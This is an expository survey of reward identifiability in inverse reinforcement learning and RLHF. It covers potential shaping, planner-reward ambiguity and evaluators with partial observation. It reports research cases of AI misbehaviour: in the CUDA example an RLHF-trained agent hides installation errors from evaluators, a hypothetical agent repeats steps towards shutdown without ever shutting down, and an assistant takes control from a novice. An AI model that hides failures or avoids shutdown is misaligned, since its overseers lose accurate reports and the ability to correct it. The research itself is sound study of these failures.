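The behaviour of a perfect agent shows which action is best but not by how much. People who sometimes choose a worse action give more information, if they make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Q(s, a) is the total reward the person expects after taking a, plus a bonus for keeping later choices varied, and λ measures how noisy the choices are. With λ = 1,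 if someone picks up the apricot 88 per cent of the time and waits 12 per cent of the time, Q is higher for picking it up than for waiting by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

But Q adds together the immediate reward and everything that comes later, and the behaviour does not show how to split the sum. Cao and colleagues prove that for any such behaviour π, and any function v that gives each state a number, exactly one reward function produces π with v as the value of each state:

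f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T gives their probabilities. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state. Since v can be anything, even an observer who knows the dynamics, the discount and the noise level can identify the reward only up to a potential.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain free. In the apricot example, the agent acts in two states with two actions in each, so there are four rewards but only two independent probabilities. This leaves the potentials of the crate and the hand undetermined.

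Economists had reached this result earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists' models of repeated choice, such as how workers choose between job offers, predict exactly the same behaviour as the noisy model in AI. Economists attribute the noise to private considerations that the observer can't see, while AI researchers attribute it to randomness in the choice. Observing more behaviour can't show which explanation is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) contains a short proof that shaping can't be detected from behaviour, because a potential changes the scores of all the actions in a state by the same amount and only the differences between scores affect the choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the earlier identification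 results to environments with infinitely many states and actions.

One reward in the set is especially uninformative. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that with λ = 1, setting v to zero gives the reward log π(a | s). In the apricot example, this is −0.13 for picking up the apricot and −2.12 for waiting. These values describe how often the person takes each action and have no connection with the plate, yet the reward fits the behaviour perfectly. It also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, so a researcher can use it to compare policies without knowing what the person wants.

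The result depends on the record containing everything that affected the choice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the record leaves out. For example, a commuter who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed would seem to dislike it.

### Ranking the sources of data

Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by the ambiguity they leave about the reward function. They treat each kind of data as a function that takes the true reward function and returns everything an observer could learn from an unlimited supply of that data. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if this output is the same for both. One kind of data is less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and more.

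| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Every optimal action of a perfect expert | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| Policy of a noisily rational person | The potential, and how an action's reward depends on its outcome |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
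| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least what noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open, and the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of any trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |

When an action's reward depends on its outcome, different rewards can predict the same behaviour. Suppose pulling a lever delivers an apricot or a lemon with equal probability. A person might value the apricot at 1 and the lemon at 0, the apricot at 0 and the lemon at 1, or the apricot at 10 and the lemon at −9. The average reward is 0.5 in each case, so all three predict that the person will pull the lever equally often.

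Comparisons of fragments narrow down the reward much better than behaviour does, because a person can judge one step at a time. Suppose someone compares picking up the apricot with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. Under the true reward both are worth 0, so at β = 1 the person should choose each half the time. Under the shaped reward picking up is worth 3.5, so the person should choose it 97 per cent of the time. Comparing whole trajectories that start at the crate would not distinguish the two rewards, because shaping lowers every total by 1.

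Noisy comparisons can be more informative than noiseless ones. A person who never makes a mistake might rank an apricot above a lemon and a lemon above nothing, but the ranking would be the same whether a lemon was worth 0.3 or 0.7 of an apricot. An agent needs this value to choose between a certain lemon and an even chance of an apricot. We can infer it from how often a person makes mistakes, but only if there is enough data to measure that frequency and the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly, which real people's mistakes may not.

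The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome. This is true of almost every source that Skalse and colleagues study when the goal is to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, for the reason the lemon example illustrates. The strange rewards for handling apricots would therefore not harm an agent that works with the same crate and plate.

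An expert who always puts out an apricot and gets the button pressed never reaches the state with a press and no apricot, so the behaviour gives very little evidence about the value of that state. A noisily rational expert would eventually try everything, and the rarity of presses without an apricot would be evidence against the button press being the objective. But if such a press is worse by 10 units and λ is 1, it happens only about once for every 22,000 correct choices. The theorem guarantees an answer with unlimited data, but in practice an answer may take far more data than anyone could collect.

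### When the environment changes

The case for learning rewards instead of copying behaviour is that rewards should carry over to new situations. Skalse and colleagues show that this can fail after even a slight change in the dynamics. At the fruit machine, rewards of 500 for an apricot and −499 for a lemon average 0.5, the same as the true rewards of 1 and 0. On a machine that delivers apricots 51 per cent of the time, they average 10.49, whereas the true rewards average 0.51. More generally, wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, we can give an action any average reward by choosing a reward function that still fits all the old behaviour.

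This is a worst case, because the theorem proves only that such functions exist, not that a learner would pick one. A learner that prefers small rewards would reject 500 and −499, though the data alone would not rule them out. The theorem also assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action.

The same machine shows how behaviour in several environments can help. Let x be the value of an apricot and y the value of a lemon. If an observer works out from the person's choices that pulling the lever is worth 0.5 when the odds are even, and 0.9 when 90 per cent of the fruit are apricots, then

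0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. If the second machine delivered 51 per cent apricots, the solution would still be unique in theory, but an error of 0.01 in the second estimate would change the difference between x and y by 1. Cao and colleagues prove that two people with the same reward function, but with different discounts or sufficiently different dynamics, together reveal the reward up to a constant. They note that the reliability of the estimate likewise depends on how different the two settings are.

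Observing people with different discount factors helps narrow down the possible rewards because a potential that cancels at one discount factor does not cancel at another. The shaped apricot rewards were designed for γ = 0.9. With these rewards, an impatient person with γ = 0.5 would earn 3.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.5 by picking up the apricot and putting it on the plate, but about 1.93 by picking it up and putting it back forever, so they would never use the plate. If the impatient person does put apricots on the plate, the shaped rewards become much less plausible. The test assumes that the two people want the same thing. If they don't, there may be no reward function that fits both, which would at least show that the assumption was wrong.

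The leftover constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can change the best behaviour when the agent can end the task. Adding 1 to the reward for every step before the apricot reaches the plate makes waiting forever worth 10, while finishing the task earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore accepts constant shifts only when researchers control the length of an episode.

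Some environments narrow down the possible rewards more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same kinds of squares but different layouts. Feedback in one grid leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than feedback in the other, because the available routes determine which combinations of squares a teacher can compare. A reward learned in the more informative grid works in both, but one learned only in the less informative grid can fail in the other. An agent doesn't always need to identify the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another review, cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied dynamics guarantee that a learned reward will transfer even when some ambiguity remains.

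### Assumptions that narrow the set

Without a second environment, researchers have to add assumptions. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state. In the apricot example, suppose they know that waiting and putting the fruit back are both worth 0. The potential adds 0.9Φ(crate) − Φ(crate) to the reward for waiting, which is zero only if Φ(crate) is zero. It then adds −Φ(hand) to the reward for putting the apricot back, so Φ(hand) must also be zero, and only the true reward is left. This works well when one action is naturally neutral, such as buying nothing. If the chosen action is not neutral, the error spreads to all the other rewards.

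Another option is to allow only rewards that depend on the state, not the action. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this identifies the reward. Shaping normally makes the reward depend on the action, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. The shaped reward depends on the state alone only if every action available in a state leads to the same average potential. In the apricot example, the agent can go from the crate to the crate or the hand, and from the hand to the crate or the plate. All three potentials must therefore be equal, so shaping can only add a constant. The restriction suits someone who cares only that there is an apricot on the plate, but it would misrepresent someone who also cares how it got there.

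Shehab and colleagues choose the simplest reward function among those that fit the behaviour. They study rewards that may change over time, which adds a new ambiguity at every step, and look for the function that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending the final period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows before starting another. They prove that this always finds the smallest number of changes. In a second version, they look for rewards made up of as few underlying features as possible. Both methods choose correctly only if the person's preferences are that simple.

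### Means and ends

Comparing trajectory fragments promised the least ambiguity, but it assumed people can judge a step without considering what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens if they cannot. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream but think vegetables are healthier. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

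Their formal example has three states, which we can picture as stages in a fruit picker's life. In the first, the picker waits for an apricot to ripen and gets a reward of 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. In the second, the picker stands on a ladder, which is unpleasant and has a reward of −1. From there the picker can stay put or move to the third state, eating the apricot, which has a large reward M. The picker then has to go back to waiting.

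Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. One round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, so the best policy earns about 0.19 per step. The worst policy climbs the ladder and stays there, earning −1 per step. Now suppose an agent has learned every reward correctly except the ladder's. The ladder is a useful step, but if the agent gives it a reward above 20/101, or about 0.2, it will prefer to stay there and so choose the worst policy.

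Marklund and colleagues then show how a standard method would produce this error. Suppose that a person who compares two fragments adds up the rewards in each one and also counts the value of the state where it ends, meaning the future reward that can be expected from there. The usual learning method assumes that the person counts only the rewards within the fragment. If the fragments are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the reward that fits best is exactly the value of each state, plus a constant. For the fruit picker, this gives:

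| State | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| On the ladder | −1 | 18.6 |
| Eating the apricot | 20 | 19.8 |

The agent that maximises the learned reward stays on the ladder forever. Unlimited data would not fix this, because the assumption about how people compare fragments is wrong. With longer fragments, the learned reward becomes a mixture of true reward and value.

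Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching a promising state, but it gives nothing extra for staying there and takes the reward back when the agent leaves. It therefore doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The learned reward in the table treats a means as an end by rewarding the agent for every step it spends on the ladder, which can change the optimal behaviour.

The theorem about learned rewards also applies to other environments, but Marklund and colleagues prove the bad outcome only for this three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the useful steps towards them are easy to repeat. They find some support in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward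 was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on. The game ended when the agent completed the level, so it could collect the final reward only once but stay on the rung indefinitely.

They also describe a more troubling case that nobody has observed. If a person wants an agent to shut down, the person will value steps towards shutting down. An agent that treats those steps as goals in themselves might keep repeating them and never shut down, because shutting down would end the reward.

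### Preferences in the state of a room

People also leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live and work. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use this evidence to infer a reward from a single observation, without watching anyone act. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

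The robot considers all the ways in which the room could have reached its present state s₀. For each candidate reward function θ, it calculates

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past trajectory that ends in s₀ | θ)

and looks for the θ that makes this probability highest, with an adjustment for its prior. Suppose that Alice has crossed the room five times, and that each time she could choose between two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she did not care about the vase, it would have survived with a probability of only 1/32. If she always avoided it, the probability is 1. A robot that began with even odds would now be 97 per cent confident that she cares. The carpet tells it much less, since the carpet would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking on it.

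Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against two others, which penalise any change to the room or any loss of options. All three protected the vase. When the room also contained a moving toy train, the robot that penalised change broke the train to keep it in the same place. The robot that reasoned about the past left it alone, because Alice's preferences did not explain the train's position. In another world, the robot had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some trees and started to pick apples. In a third, a battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and supplied the last battery. The methods that penalised side effects supplied it only when the designers had already included the train in the reward.

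The robot also concluded that Alice disliked batteries. Whether she wanted to get rid of batteries or keep the train running, the room would look nearly the same, so, as usual, it is hard to tell from the room which she wanted. The ambiguity was harmless here because both wishes favour putting the battery in the train.

The method needs several strong assumptions. The robot must know how the environment works, or it can't separate what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway. The designers must supply the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and the worlds must be small enough for the robot to go through every state. Alice must act almost rationally. The robot also needs an estimate of how long she has been active. If the estimate is much too long, two apples in the basket suggest that she hardly wanted any, since she could have picked many more. If it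 is too short, her few actions could have served almost any goal.

Finally, the robot needs a prior over how the room began. In one test, it knew that Alice had started in a corner from which no sensible route went near the vase. The intact vase was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot considered every starting position equally likely, some possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided breaking it. The robot behaved correctly when it was less certain where Alice had started, even though its earlier knowledge was true.

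Some preferences leave no such trace. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so without any human effort. A robot that looked only for the results of human action would find no evidence of this preference.

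## Inferring goals when a person's errors and beliefs are unknown

Most identification theorems assume that people choose perfectly or make mistakes according to a known formula. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and they act on beliefs that may be false. Someone who avoids an option may dislike it, have planned badly, or not know that it is good.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a learner can infer about a person's reward function without knowing how rational the person is. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, and that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

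### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, which gives an action for every state, so it contains all the person's skill and biases. The observed behaviour π is

π = p(R)

and any pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is a possible explanation of the person.

A novice chess player wants to win but overlooks threats. The table lists this explanation of the player's moves and four others that predict the same move in every position.

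| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries to get reward, but overlooks threats | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Wants to win and plays badly |
| Fixed: returns these moves for any reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever move the novice makes, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
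| Anti-greedy: picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever move the novice makes, 0 for any other | Hates exactly these moves and always makes them |
| Reversed: tries to avoid reward, but overlooks threats | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | Wants to lose and plays as if trying to win |

The fixed, greedy and anti-greedy planners give degenerate solutions for any person. If the reward is 1 for π(s), the action the person takes in state s, and 0 for every other action, then the greedy planner always picks π(s). Negating this reward makes π(s) the lowest-scoring action, so the anti-greedy planner, which minimises reward, picks it too. The reversed explanation similarly negates both the planner and the reward. If −p is the planner that treats R as p would treat −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

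The five explanations predict the same moves but call for different kinds of help. An assistant that accepted the natural explanation would point out threats to the novice. One that accepted the reversed explanation would help the novice lose, and one that believed the reward was always zero would have no reason to do anything.

Every other reward function also fits the novice's behavior, because we can combine it with the fixed planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that Everitt and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted corruption therefore applies here, so no policy can guarantee that the assistant's regret will be less than half of the worst possible regret.

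Observing the person in a second environment helped with the fruit machines because the observer knew the choice rule and could use it to turn each choice into an equation about rewards. An observer who doesn't know the rule can't do this. If the novice also plays draughts, we can add the draughts moves to the fixed planner's list, and "1 for whatever move the novice makes" already covers them. We can also treat any number of environments as one large environment, where the same proof applies. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the learner knows the person's full policy from the start, so further observation would add nothing.

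### Whether simplicity picks out the true pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They argue as follows:

1. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
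2. Short additions also turn a program for the behaviour into a program for each degenerate pair. For the fixed planner, the addition is an instruction to ignore the reward. For the greedy planner, it is a search for the highest reward and a test of whether an action matches the behaviour.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

Suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the additions bring each degenerate pair to 10,100. If the true pair takes 12,000 bits, a prior that gives an L-bit program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ will overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pairs. But if the true pair is itself the simplest, the same prior favours it over each degenerate pair by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The three steps therefore show that simplicity fails only if the true pair is also substantially more complex than the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann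 conjecture.

The true pair of goals and decision process has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such facts are already part of the behaviour, so including them need not make the pair more complex than the behaviour.

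The better argument is that separating aims from mistakes requires information that behaviour does not contain. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that derives people's aims from their behaviour, but none is generally accepted.

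The conjecture is plausible, but it depends on how brains produce behaviour. In physics, the history of the world results from applying laws to starting conditions. Physicists find useful laws even though a "law" that gives this history for any starting conditions would fit equally well. The shortest program for the history probably computes it from the real laws, so a program for that "law" would have to include them and add an extra instruction. The same could be true of people if brains computed actions from something like a stored reward function. If behaviour comes from many separate habits and impulses, the shortest program for it need not contain anything we would recognise as the person's aims.

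The reversed pair is a harder problem for simplicity because it does not depend on the conjecture. A program that looks for the lowest score is about as short as one that looks for the highest, and changing the sign of a reward function takes very little code. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to think the novice wants to win rather than lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length does not help. The greedy planner would be slow if it worked out the person's behaviour again for every available action, but a planner that receives the reward function as program code can check for this special case and compute the behaviour only once. Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function does not help either, since the greedy planner and the zero reward are both about as simple as possible. Requiring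 the two to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but it would still allow mixtures that use the fixed planner in some states and the greedy planner in others.

All these results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would have to know the true pair first.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

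People constantly infer one another's aims, and they often agree on what those aims are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" cover which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, people might assume that someone who looks upset after losing a game wanted to win it.

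That assumption would rule out the reversed explanation of the novice, but it would not show how much the novice cared. Asking people does not fully solve the problem either, because their accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Normative assumptions would make inference possible, but nobody has a list of the ones an artificial learner needs.

Some of the missing evidence may be in the person's private thoughts. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing confidently. Her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, and she calls instead of folding. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence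 that he will.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to be sure that a variable named "Bob's behaviour" really referred to Bob's behaviour, and brains do not have labelled variables. Interpreting her brain would therefore raise Wentworth's pointers problem again.

Researchers can also learn the planner from tasks where they know the reward. Suppose they pay some chess players to win and others to lose. If the two groups play differently, the planner does not ignore the reward. The researchers can also rule out the reversed planner, because they know which result each player wanted. They can then fit a planner to these games and use it to infer rewards in other tasks.

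This works only if the players want the money and have the same biases in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) calls constant bias across tasks a very strong assumption, though one that is key to its algorithms. The assumption may well be false if anchoring differs even between chocolate and wine.

Researchers can also limit how irrational they assume the planner to be. The experiments in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* suggest that an algorithm might learn systematic biases while keeping its model of the planner close to optimal, but they used simple simulated problems, not real people.

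A limit on irrationality excludes different explanations depending on how researchers measure irrationality. One measure is the regret of the person's behaviour under the inferred reward function. The fixed planner with zero reward gives zero regret, because every policy earns the same reward. The greedy planner also gives zero regret, because the person always receives the maximum reward. A limit on regret would therefore exclude the anti-greedy and reversed explanations of the novice but keep these two, which are also degenerate.

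A stricter limit would require the planner to do nearly as well as possible for every reward function. This excludes the fixed planner and the greedy planner, which fails whenever earning reward requires thinking ahead. But a perfectly rational planner satisfies any such limit, and if the reward is 1 for whatever move the novice makes, that planner reproduces every blunder. Researchers would have to restrict the reward function too, for example by letting it depend on the results of games but not on individual moves.

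Even an assistant that inferred the correct pair might not respect the person's choices. Suppose the novice wins 20 per cent of games and the assistant could win 90 per cent by controlling the moves. An assistant that simply maximised the novice's reward would take control. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. By this definition, leaving an irrational person alone can also count as overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not capture self-determination.

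### Separating preferences from beliefs

Suppose a commuter can take a bridge or a longer road. The bridge saves 10 minutes if it is open and costs 20 if it is closed. Let q be the probability the commuter gives to the bridge being closed, and let d be how much the commuter dislikes bridges, measured in minutes. The longer road is then better, from the commuter's point of view, by

20q − 10(1 − q) + d = 30q + d − 10

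If the commuter's noisy choices show that this advantage is 6 minutes, then 30q + d = 16. The commuter may think the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of being closed and barely dislike bridges (d = 1), or think the chance is only 10 per cent and dislike them a lot (d = 13). More observations of the same choice would not show which explanation is right.

The usual solution, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If the bridge is closed on 5 per cent of days, this assumption gives d = 14.5. A navigation system that used this estimate would route the commuter away from the bridge, even if the commuter only needed to be told that it was open.

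The opposite solution is to assume the reward is known and infer the beliefs. If the commuter has no feelings about bridges, q is 0.53. The survey cites a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. By restricting the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. They attributed poor choices of direction to distorted beliefs. Assuming a known reward is reasonable in professional sport, but rewards are rarely known elsewhere.

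Inferring preferences and beliefs together is much harder. With three states and two actions, six unknown rewards must be inferred from three independent probabilities of behaviour, and the person's beliefs about which state follows each action add another twelve unknowns. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the environment, do not avoid the problem, because they implicitly assume rational expectations.

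Some researchers assume more about how people make decisions. Models of rational inattention assume that getting information takes effort, and observers estimate this effort together with the rewards. Cognitive scientists model people as planners who may act on false beliefs. But the survey finds relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or on determining whether their poor choices come from poor planning or false beliefs.

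### Evaluators who see part of the state

Beliefs matter in the same way when people judge an AI system's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the evaluators see only part of the state in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

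In their model, the AI system sees the whole sequence of states s, but the evaluator sees only observations o. The evaluator has a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind those observations. If G(s) is the true total reward of a sequence, the evaluator values the observations at

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

and compares them with the usual noisy choice rule. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the states themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited data RLHF learns V instead of G, up to a constant. The trained system maximises how good its behaviour looks.

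In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. The driver alone is worth 1, the driver with CUDA is worth 11, and the driver with a failed CUDA installation is worth −4. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

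Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The expected value of such a log to the evaluator is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | How good it looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
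| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides errors, even though logging them is better. A more suspicious evaluator would change this only by assigning a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, the point at which a missing message looks as bad as a reported error.

An evaluator's suspicion can also lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose the installation works only 10 per cent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator estimates its value at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging any error is worth −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly, while it puts trying the installation and hiding errors at −2.86. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail,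 so that the evaluator can see it isn't hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues call the concealed errors deceptive inflation, because the agent improves its apparent performance by making the evaluator overestimate it more. They call the pointless installation overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions.

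They prove that at least one of the two occurs whenever RLHF, in this model, prefers a worse policy to the best one. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. So a worse policy can look better than the best one only if it has a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best one.

### When the learner knows what the evaluator believes

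Lang and colleagues show that even a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs does not always let the learner work back from V to G. Two candidates for G produce the same feedback if, for every possible observation, their difference averages to the same constant under the evaluator's beliefs.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that suppresses errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only their average value, 11. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. Values of 111 with the command and −89 without it fit the feedback equally well, and an agent using them would always suppress errors.

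Lang and colleagues tested the remedy with simulated evaluators. At the settings in the table, a learner with the correct model of beliefs still hid errors. In three other cases, it found the best policy but standard RLHF did not. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that case.

The ambiguity sometimes disappears. In another example, a successful installation of NumPy, a library for the Python programming language, leaves no message. The log looks the same if the agent installs only Python and stops. Suppose the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that NumPy is there and values this log at 5.5. Comparisons of other logs show that Python alone is worth 1, so the value x of Python with NumPy must satisfy

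0.1 × 1 + 0.9x = 5.5

which gives x = 6. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

### Beliefs about features

In a realistic task, nobody could specify the probability an evaluator assigns to every sequence of states, and people do not form such detailed beliefs anyway. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs through features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by that feature's reward. The evaluator's score uses the same rewards, but with the feature strengths the evaluator believes are present.

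An earlier experiment illustrates the idea. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators who watched a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could treat their approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good.

The method can even correct an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose an evaluator gives a valid program a score of 3 and overlooks its security flaw. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any program, the feedback contains no information about flaws, and a learner could conclude that they are desirable. Now suppose the evaluator notices the same flaw in another valid program and gives it −7. If v is the reward for validity and f the reward for the flaw, then

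v = 3

v + f = −7

so f is −10. The learner can then lower the value of the first program from 3 to −7. Lang and Forré prove that feedback is sufficient if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed were present. The evaluator may miss some flaws, but has to notice each kind at least once.

Inferring the goal also requires knowing which features are really present and which ones the evaluator noticed. Lang and Forré suggest, without testing it, that a capable pretrained AI model could supply both. The model's internal activations would represent the real features. Researchers could represent what the evaluator notices by prompting the model to imitate a typical evaluator, or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They would fit a linear function that predicts the human scores from the activations of this imitation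 evaluator, then apply the function to the activations of the full model.

Lang and Forré consider imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what its activations represent. If the imitation evaluator's activations still represented the flaw that the human overlooked, the learner would treat the score of 3 as approval of a program that the human knew had a security flaw.

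## How function approximation picks one function among many

Lang and Forré's proposal ends with fitting a linear function to human scores. Such a fit produces one function, which gives a value for every input, even one very unlike the data. Many other objective functions may fit the data equally well. The inductive bias of a function approximator (a model with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network) is whatever leads it to one of these functions rather than the others. The bias can come from the model's architecture, input features, initial parameters or training method.

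### A linear model of the apricot and the button

Suppose a linear model predicts reward from two features. The apricot feature is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if not. The button feature is 2 if the button is down and 0 if not, perhaps because the button is large and close to the camera. The predicted reward is

w₁ × (apricot feature) + w₂ × (button feature)

In training, the apricot and the button press always occur together, with a reward of 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit these data perfectly, including (1, 0), which puts weight only on the apricot, and (0, 0.5), which puts weight only on the button.

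Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. In a linear model, each weight changes in proportion to its feature, so w₂ changes twice as much as w₁. If the weights start at zero and each step halves the error, they go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), then to (0.15, 0.3), and approach (0.2, 0.4). The trained model scores an apricot alone at 0.2 and a button press alone at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

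*Direction Matters* (2020) explains why this happens in general. Every gradient descent step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move at right angles to those inputs. Here, adding 2 to w₁ and subtracting 1 from w₂ would leave the prediction for the training example unchanged, so gradient descent never moves the weights in that direction. It therefore finds the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

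If the apricot and button features have sizes a and b, and the weights start at zero, the apricot alone scores a²/(a² + b²) and the button alone scores b²/(a² + b²). Swapping the sizes reverses the preference without changing the world, the rewards or the meaning of either feature. The preference therefore depends on how strongly the input represents each feature.

The starting point matters too. If earlier training had left the weights at (0.5, 0), the nearest perfect fit would be (0.6, 0.2), which favours the apricot even though the button feature is larger.

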